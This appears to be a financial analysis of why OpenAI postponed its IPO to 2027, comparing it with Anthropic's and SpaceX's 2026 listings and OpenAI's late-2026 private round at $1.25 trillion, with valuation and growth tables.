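Anthropic set aside up to 20% of its IPO shares for individual investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). If they took the full 20% of the 980 million shares, they paid about $16 billion. OpenAI would probably want many of the same buyers, since millions of people already use ChatGPT. Some may not have enough savings to invest in both companies, so crowding out is more plausible among individuals than among large funds. But individuals who bought Anthropic because it was the only AI company they could choose could sell some of those shares to buy OpenAI.

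Anthropic's lock-ups start to end on December 15, when employees and early investors will be free to sell up to 303 million shares, Parekh reports. Those shares were worth about $37 billion at the December 3 price, three to six times what Nasdaq-100 funds are estimated to buy on December 21. Insiders will not sell all of them, but other investors will have to buy whatever they do sell. More lock-ups will end over the following year.

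The release of Anthropic employees' shares for sale could matter more to OpenAI than Anthropic's IPO itself. If OpenAI went public in the first half of 2027, it would do so in the middle of these releases, when investors could also buy large amounts of Anthropic stock from employees. The employees who sold would then have cash to invest, though many will want to put it into something other than AI.

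### What earlier IPOs did to other stocks

Braun and Larrain (2009), in *Do IPOs Affect the Prices of Other Stocks?*, tested for crowding out with 254 IPOs in emerging markets. They reasoned that a large new stock changes what investors as a group have to own. After a big bank lists, for example, investors hold more banking risk, so they will keep their other bank shares only at a lower price. The price of shares in a food company should hardly change.

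The study therefore compared similar stocks, whose prices tend to move with the new company's, with dissimilar ones, whose prices do not. If similar stocks fall 3% in the month of an IPO and dissimilar ones fall 1%, the two-point gap is a better measure of the IPO's effect than the 3% fall, because news that affects the whole market should move both groups. Braun and Larrain found that similar stocks fell relative to the others and that the effect lasted. It was stronger for larger IPOs and in countries less open to foreign investors.

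These results support the milder version of crowding out. The size of Anthropic's IPO should strengthen the effect, but the US market's openness to investors worldwide should weaken it. The study also measured the prices of stocks already trading, not the success of the next IPO. Any effect on OpenAI would come mostly through Anthropic's share price, which banks and investors will look at when they decide what OpenAI is worth.

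*The New Game in Town* (Hsu, Reed and Rocholl, 2010) found a similar pattern but explained it differently. Companies' share prices tended to fall when a competitor completed an IPO and rise when a competitor withdrew one. Their businesses also did worse after the competitor listed. The paper concluded that an IPO gives a company an advantage over its competitors, partly because it has more money to spend. Anthropic's $117.6 billion could therefore hurt OpenAI even if investors had unlimited cash, since Anthropic can use the money to buy computing and win customers.

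Evidence also suggests that investors learn from earlier offerings. In *IPO Market Cycles*, Lowry and Schwert (2002) found that more companies file for IPOs after new shares have jumped on their first day of trading. They traced this mainly to information that emerges while companies are preparing to list. Good news about one company raises its price and encourages others to follow, whereas a fixed pool of money would have the opposite effect.

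### Did SpaceX crowd out Anthropic?

Anthropic's IPO is the best recent test of the claim, because it came only five months after SpaceX's. Anthropic enlarged its offering, priced its shares above the top of its range and raised more than SpaceX had, even though technology shares had been falling for several weeks. If there had been a fixed pool of money for giant AI offerings, it should have had to sell fewer shares or accept a low price. An unnamed early investor told the BBC that demand reached ten times the number of shares on offer, Inquisitr reports. The real demand was probably lower, because investors often ask for more shares than they want when they expect the banks to cut their orders.

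The evidence rules out a fixed pool of money, but SpaceX could still have reduced Anthropic's price a little. Some people had expected a valuation of $2 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026), and Anthropic got $1.5 trillion. Its shares also fell below the IPO price of $83 within a week, which suggests that demand at that price was weaker than the first day implied. But the fall in technology shares explains both facts at least as well, and Anthropic's shares soon recovered.

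The market's fall on Anthropic's first day is weak evidence of crowding out too. Investors may have sold other technology shares to pay for Anthropic, but the broader S&P 500 also fell more than 2%, and Nvidia was facing a scandal over its chief executive's resignation.

PitchBook's Kyle Stanford had suggested that the three companies could either open up the IPO market or take it over and shut out everyone else. The market has so far stayed open to large companies. The South Korean chipmaker SK Hynix raised $26.5 billion in July, a month after SpaceX, in what was then the second-largest IPO ever. Smaller companies could still have trouble getting investors' attention, even if three or four giants succeed. OpenAI is one of the three companies Stanford described, so it is more likely to crowd out others than to be shut out.

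### What this means for OpenAI

OpenAI has had more trouble raising money than Anthropic. In December it was still trying to complete a $20 billion private round, after cutting its target valuation to $1.25 trillion. Competition with Anthropic for the same investors could be part of the reason, since Nvidia and Microsoft took part in both OpenAI's March round and Anthropic's private sale, and few other investors can invest that much. However, the seven companies together paid Anthropic $26 billion, less than Nvidia alone had promised OpenAI in March, so it is hard to argue that Anthropic used up their money.

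OpenAI's own results are a simpler explanation. Its third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, against Anthropic's $17 billion, and its operating loss was 24 times Anthropic's, though EconoTimes warns that the two companies' accounting differs. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier. Anthropic received 55% of what businesses spend on access to AI models through software, nearly twice OpenAI's share.

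OpenAI was also asking for a high price. The table divides each valuation by four times the company's third-quarter revenue.

| Valuation | Amount | Third-quarter revenue × 4 | Price per dollar of annual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic at its IPO price | $1.5 trillion | $68 billion | $22 |
| Anthropic on December 3 | About $2.2 trillion | $68 billion | $32 |
| OpenAI in its March round | $852 billion | $40 billion | $21 |
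| OpenAI's target for its private round | $1.25 trillion | $40 billion | $31 |

OpenAI's target valuation was about 40% higher per dollar of revenue than Anthropic's IPO valuation, even though OpenAI had larger losses and less revenue. Investors could refuse that price even if they had plenty of money. At Anthropic's IPO ratio of valuation to revenue, OpenAI would be worth about $880 billion, close to its March valuation.

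Anthropic's shares have since risen so much that OpenAI's target no longer looks unusual by this measure. If investors mainly learn from earlier listings, OpenAI should find it easier to raise money at $1.25 trillion than it did in November. If OpenAI still cannot complete the round while Anthropic's shares stay near $120, the most likely reason would be doubts about OpenAI, because investors would be paying that price for another AI company.

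OpenAI could afford even a substantial discount caused by the earlier offerings. Suppose it is worth $1 trillion before it raises $60 billion, but those offerings reduce the price investors will pay by 10%. It would have to sell 6.25% of the company instead of 5.7%, which would cost existing shareholders about $6 billion. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, so this is less than two months of cash burn. If it needed the money, it would have little reason to wait just to avoid the discount, though it could reduce the discount by leaving more time after Anthropic's IPO. If OpenAI listed in late April 2027 or later, the gap would be at least as long as the one between SpaceX's IPO and Anthropic's.

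## The trillion-dollar price and the delay to 2027

On June 25, 2026, 17 days after OpenAI announced its draft S-1, the New York Times reported that the company was leaning towards a listing in 2027. The newspaper cited three people involved in the discussions. OpenAI had been aiming to list in the third or fourth quarter of 2026 and had hired bankers and lawyers, according to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion*.

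### The advisers' two options

OpenAI's advisers told Altman the company could list in 2027 at a valuation of $1 trillion, or sooner at a lower one. Altman called anything below $1 trillion a "nonstarter".

The advisers worried about volatile technology stocks and thought individual investors would show little enthusiasm. They also pointed to SpaceX, whose shares had fallen 24%, from a high of $202 to $153.

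No adviser can guarantee a price a year in advance, so the first option was uncertain. In choosing it, Altman was betting that OpenAI's results or the market would improve.

It is unclear how large an increase Altman was asking for. The Decoder compares the $1 trillion with OpenAI's pre-money valuation of $730 billion, a rise of 37%. Compared with the post-money valuation of $852 billion, the rise is 17%. If the $1 trillion included $60 billion raised in the IPO, the rise from the post-money valuation would be 10%.

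The higher price would make little difference to OpenAI's finances. The company could raise $60 billion by selling about 5.7% of itself instead of 6.6%, which is a weak reason to wait a year. The price matters more to existing shareholders, and to a company that wants to look as valuable as its competitors.

Other news organisations soon supported the new date. According to *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026), Bloomberg reported on June 26 that OpenAI was considering a listing as late as 2027, and CNBC reported that the company had held no pre-IPO meetings with investors. OpenAI's executives later publicly confirmed 2027. The three unnamed people are still the only sources for the "nonstarter" remark.

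### Why SoftBank's shares fell

The Japanese investment company SoftBank expected to have about $65 billion invested in OpenAI by October. Hopes of an IPO had recently lifted SoftBank's market value above Toyota's. After the reports of a delay, SoftBank's shares fell by as much as 13% in a day, their steepest drop since August 2024. Shares in Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, the banks reportedly working on the listing, slipped too.

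Hiroki Takei, a strategist at Resona Holdings, told Bloomberg that an IPO would give a large part of SoftBank's holdings a transparent market price and reduce its "conglomerate discount", the amount by which a holding company's shares trade below the value of what it owns. A delay of several months postpones those benefits. This may explain why SoftBank lost so much even though OpenAI's earnings are unaffected.

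Suppose a holding company has $200 billion of assets, but investors distrust its estimates and value it at $140 billion, a discount of 30%. If a listing cut the discount to 15%, the company would be worth $170 billion, or 21% more, with the same assets. SoftBank's shareholders had expected an early listing despite OpenAI's statement of June 8, and had apparently paid for some of that gain in advance.

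### From "2027 or sooner" to "not 2026"

Friar told employees on August 19 that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027" but could still list in 2026 if "our business continues to inflect", meaning if growth kept speeding up. PYMNTS reported the remarks in *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027* (2026), citing CNBC, which relied on unnamed sources. Friar also told employees not to worry if Anthropic listed first, because "we are running our own race". Anthropic had by then overtaken OpenAI on revenue, as Dina (2026) noted in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*.

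Altman ruled out an IPO in 2026 in his Fortune interview of September 11, citing safety. "We don't feel pressure on that," he said of going public, as Ma reported. He added that OpenAI would list when its business was ready and the time was right for society. His statement is firmer evidence than the June and August reports because it was on the record.

In *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, Garfinkle (2026) took the safety concerns seriously but wondered whether it was easier to talk about "apocalyptic fears of the future than concerns of the present". Altman could still have chosen to go public in 2026, since OpenAI had more than three months left and Anthropic later went from a public S-1 to a final price in 23 days.

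On November 4, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at a Wall Street Journal conference that he believed the company would be ready to list in 2027. He said yes when asked whether it could actually do so, according to *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (Kitson, 2026). His statement was also on the record, but "ready" is a weaker commitment than Friar's "will be".

On December 1, the Financial Times reported a narrower date for the IPO, the first half of 2027, citing six people familiar with OpenAI's fundraising. Altman and Brockman have publicly supported 2027, but neither is known to have committed to the first half of the year.

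### The private round of late 2026

OpenAI began raising more private money the same month Altman ruled out a 2026 listing. Investors had approached the company with proposals in September, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI拟融资至多300亿美元，投前估值1.25万亿美元* (2026), a Chinese summary of a CNBC report.

| Date in 2026 | Amount | Valuation | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-September | — | $1.2 trillion | First reports of talks |
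| September | $30 billion | At least $1.4 trillion | OpenAI's opening target |
| October 22 | Up to $30 billion | $1.25 trillion | Lower price after investors objected |
| October 30 | About $20 billion | $1.25 trillion | Smaller target |
| November 6 | $11 billion | $1.25 trillion | First payments arrive |
| December 1 | Up to $20 billion | $1.25 trillion | More time for investors to commit |

The $1.2 trillion figure comes from Hilotin's *OpenAI targets mind-boggling $1.2 trillion valuation in shock new funding talks*. EconoTimes' *Financial Times Reports OpenAI Seeks $20 Billion at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) noted that OpenAI had not publicly confirmed the round, so all these amounts come from unnamed people or from documents that reporters saw.

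OpenAI first cut its price after lowering its annualised revenue figure from about $70 billion in September to $50 billion in October. The lower figure raised the ratio of its $1.4 trillion valuation to revenue from 20 to 28. Keeping the ratio at 20 would have required a price of $1 trillion, but OpenAI cut the price by only 11%, so investors who had relied on the September figure were now paying more for each dollar of revenue.

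OpenAI wanted its funding round signed by the end of October, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*. Sources described the round to CNBC as an "opportunistic" bridge to an IPO. Kitson reported that OpenAI hoped to complete it before Anthropic listed and wanted a cushion in case its own listing was delayed. But OpenAI was still looking for money on December 1, twelve days after Anthropic's shares began trading. By then, anyone who wanted to own part of an AI lab could buy Anthropic's shares and sell them the next day.

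Reports of the amount raised differ. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) cites Bloomberg's sources as saying that investors had sent OpenAI $11 billion on November 6, with up to $9 billion more to come. Six days later, a social media post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) attributed a $15 billion figure to CNBC. The Financial Times was still reporting about $11 billion in December. CNBC may have included money promised but not yet paid, and $11 billion has better support as the amount received.

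At the rate of spending OpenAI forecasts for the fourth quarter, $11 billion would last about ten weeks. But the company did not urgently need the money. It already had more than $100 billion in cash, so it could keep its price and wait for more investors.

Some investors complained about how OpenAI had run the round. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*, reported that one financial adviser told the Financial Times that none of their wealthy clients had shown interest and that there had been "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*, reported that some backers were annoyed that OpenAI had presented the lower valuation as a benefit to them. The smaller target and the extended deadline are better evidence of weak demand than the lack of interest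 among one adviser's clients.

The expected investors included Abu Dhabi's MGX, Coatue, Founders Fund, Sequoia Capital, Andreessen Horowitz and SoftBank. SoftBank would therefore be investing more money before its existing stake had a market price.

### Pre-money or post-money?

CNBC reported on October 22 that the $1.25 trillion valuation did not include the new money, and both Dina and 凤凰网 repeat this. The post-money valuation will be $1.27 trillion if OpenAI raises the full $20 billion, or $1.261 trillion with only the $11 billion.

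OpenAI's valuation therefore rose by 47% between the two rounds, from $852 billion after the March money to $1.25 trillion before the new money.

### What a price for 1.6% of a company means

Investors who put in $20 billion would buy about 1.6% of OpenAI, and the price they paid would set the value of the other 98.4%. The $11 billion OpenAI had received by November bought about 0.9%.

A few optimistic buyers are enough to set the price in a private round. An IPO of $60 billion would need three times as much money, much of it from investors who had turned down the private round or never received an offer. The price would have to be low enough to attract them.

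Private buyers can also have other reasons to accept a high price. OpenAI was negotiating for more computing power from the United Arab Emirates (UAE) while UAE investors were preparing to lead the round, one person told CNBC. An investor with an interest in that deal might pay more than a pension fund would. Private investors also often get protections that ordinary shareholders lack, such as the right to get their money back first if the company is sold. The terms of OpenAI's round are secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the $1.25 trillion depends on such deals or protections.

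Two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to list at a valuation below $1.25 trillion unless investors became more positive about AI. The table shows what would happen to $1 million invested in each of the two 2026 rounds. It assumes the current round reaches $20 billion and ignores other changes in the number of shares.

| OpenAI's value at its IPO, before new money | $1 million invested in March | $1 million invested in the late-2026 round |
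|---|---|---|
| $1.5 trillion | $1.73 million | $1.18 million |
| $1.25 trillion | $1.44 million | $984,000 |
| $1 trillion | $1.16 million | $787,000 |
| $852 billion | $984,000 | $671,000 |

A listing at $1 trillion in June would have given every earlier investor a profit. The private round gave OpenAI more time, but it also raised the valuation the company needs for all its investors to profit. If OpenAI listed at $1 trillion in 2027, the newest investors would lose about a fifth of their money.

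Employees who received shares at the new valuation would lose as much, and OpenAI might have to hand out more shares to keep them.

Longer-serving employees who sold shares to OpenAI in the summer have a different complaint, which is that they sold for too little. OpenAI bought about $7 billion of stock at the March valuation and was selling new shares for 47% more within three months. The stock they sold would have been worth about $3.3 billion more on paper in November. Few of them could have sold at that price, though, since the money from the new round went to the company.

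### How much growth the price assumes

In March, investors valued OpenAI at more than twice the $380 billion at which Anthropic had raised money in February, according to Neowin's *OpenAI becomes a $852 billion giant with record-breaking $122B funding round*. Anthropic's valuation rose to $965 billion in May and $1.5 trillion at its IPO, roughly quadrupling in nine months.

Whether OpenAI is expensive depends on how fast its revenue will grow. A rough calculation of the growth that each price requires needs three assumptions:

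- Investors want a return of 15% a year for five years.
- At the end, the company is worth eight times its annual revenue.
- The company issues no more shares in the meantime.

The revenue it needs after five years is then:

valuation × 1.15⁵ ÷ 8

The table uses post-money valuations and each company's annualized revenue at the time. The March revenue figure is OpenAI's $2 billion a month multiplied by 12. The figures for the two later deals are third-quarter revenue multiplied by four.

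| Deal | Valuation | Annual revenue | Price per dollar of revenue | Revenue needed after five years | Growth needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March round | $852 billion | $24 billion | $36 | $214 billion | 55% |
| OpenAI, late-2026 round | $1.27 trillion | $40 billion | $32 | $319 billion | 51% |
| Anthropic, IPO | $1.5 trillion | $68 billion | $22 | $377 billion | 41% |

Per dollar of revenue, OpenAI's new price is slightly lower than its March price, because revenue has grown faster than the valuation, but it is still well above Anthropic's. Using the $50 billion of annualised revenue would reduce OpenAI's price to about $25 per dollar of revenue, but an end-of-quarter figure would lower Anthropic's too, since its revenue was also rising quickly.

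The assumptions favor OpenAI. It expects to burn another $233 billion from 2027 to 2030 and will probably sell shares to pay for some of it. If the number of shares rose by 20%, revenue would have to grow by 57% a year instead of 51%. If thin profits meant that investors would pay only six times revenue in five years, revenue would have to grow by 60% a year even without new shares. Some investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI should not have the same valuation as Anthropic because OpenAI's losses are much larger.

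OpenAI's own forecast, however, is far above what the price requires. The company expects revenue of $350 billion in 2030, about a year before an investor in the late-2026 round would need it to reach $319 billion. Anyone who believes the forecast should consider $1.25 trillion cheap, so the difficulty of filling the round suggests that many investors do not believe it.

### OpenAI's reply

In response to the Financial Times, OpenAI said its annualised revenue had risen by more than 70% in the third quarter and its annualised revenue from businesses had doubled. It also claimed 1.2 billion weekly users and nearly 100 million paying customers, up from more than 900 million users and 50 million subscribers in March.

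Deutscher gives a similar growth figure, 77%, but describes it as growth over a year. That is probably a mistake, because OpenAI's quarterly revenue nearly tripled over the same year. Growth of 77% within the quarter fits the other figures much better. It implies annualised revenue of about $28 billion at the end of June, which is close to four times OpenAI's second-quarter revenue, or about $27 billion.

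The growth was real. Brockman said in November that business had been slow in the first half of the year and had picked up after OpenAI launched GPT-5.6. The user numbers also show that ChatGPT was no longer stuck at around 900 million weekly users, as it had seemed to be in June.

But OpenAI was describing a quarter that had ended two months earlier, and its annualised revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November. That was in line with its forecast of nearly $13 billion for the fourth quarter, so OpenAI had not missed a target. However, it was no longer growing at the rate it cited to defend its price, and it needs to return to that rate to reach $105 billion in 2027.

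### Which reason fits the order of events?

Reporters and OpenAI's executives have given several reasons for the delay. Each implies something about when OpenAI should list, so they can be compared with what happened.

| Reason | Main source | When OpenAI should list | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Three unnamed people, June | When investors will pay $1 trillion | A few private investors paid more, for about 1% of the company |
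| SpaceX's falling shares | The same people | When a large AI listing does well | Anthropic's did well in November, but OpenAI kept to 2027 |
| Unready finances | Friar's remarks to employees, August | Sooner if growth speeds up | Growth sped up, but Altman ruled out 2026 before the quarter ended |
| Self-improving AI | Altman's Slack message, June | Later if a takeoff looks nearer | The evidence grew, but the planned date did not move back |
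| Safety | Altman on the record, September | When the company and society are ready | OpenAI was already leaning towards 2027 in June |

SpaceX's shares can explain some caution in June, but not much of the delay after November, when investors paid more than the planned price range for Anthropic's shares. It is too early to rule out SpaceX's shares as a reason completely, because OpenAI had only two weeks to react before the Financial Times published its report.

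Safety is the only reason Altman has publicly given for ruling out a 2026 listing. The resignation at Anthropic and the resulting public alarm came in September, so they cannot have caused the delay that the New York Times reported in June. They may have turned a preference for 2027 into a decision. In the 23 days between Friar's remarks and Altman's interview, OpenAI went from possibly listing in 2026 to ruling it out. But investors also began offering it private money that month, which made waiting easier.

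Of the explanations for the delay, price best fits the sequence of events. In June, Altman reportedly chose a later listing at a $1 trillion valuation over an earlier one at a lower valuation, and OpenAI has kept to that choice since. The November payments, made at a $1.25 trillion valuation, don't count against this explanation, because selling 1% of the company to a few willing buyers does not show that the public would buy a larger stake at the same valuation.

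OpenAI could not get that price sooner largely because of its finances. The company had a slow first half, lost far more than Anthropic and lowered its main revenue figure by $20 billion in October. In autumn 2025, before SpaceX listed or Altman set his price, Friar had also reportedly told associates that OpenAI was aiming to list in 2027. The delay from late 2026 may therefore have been a return to the finance chief's original plan.
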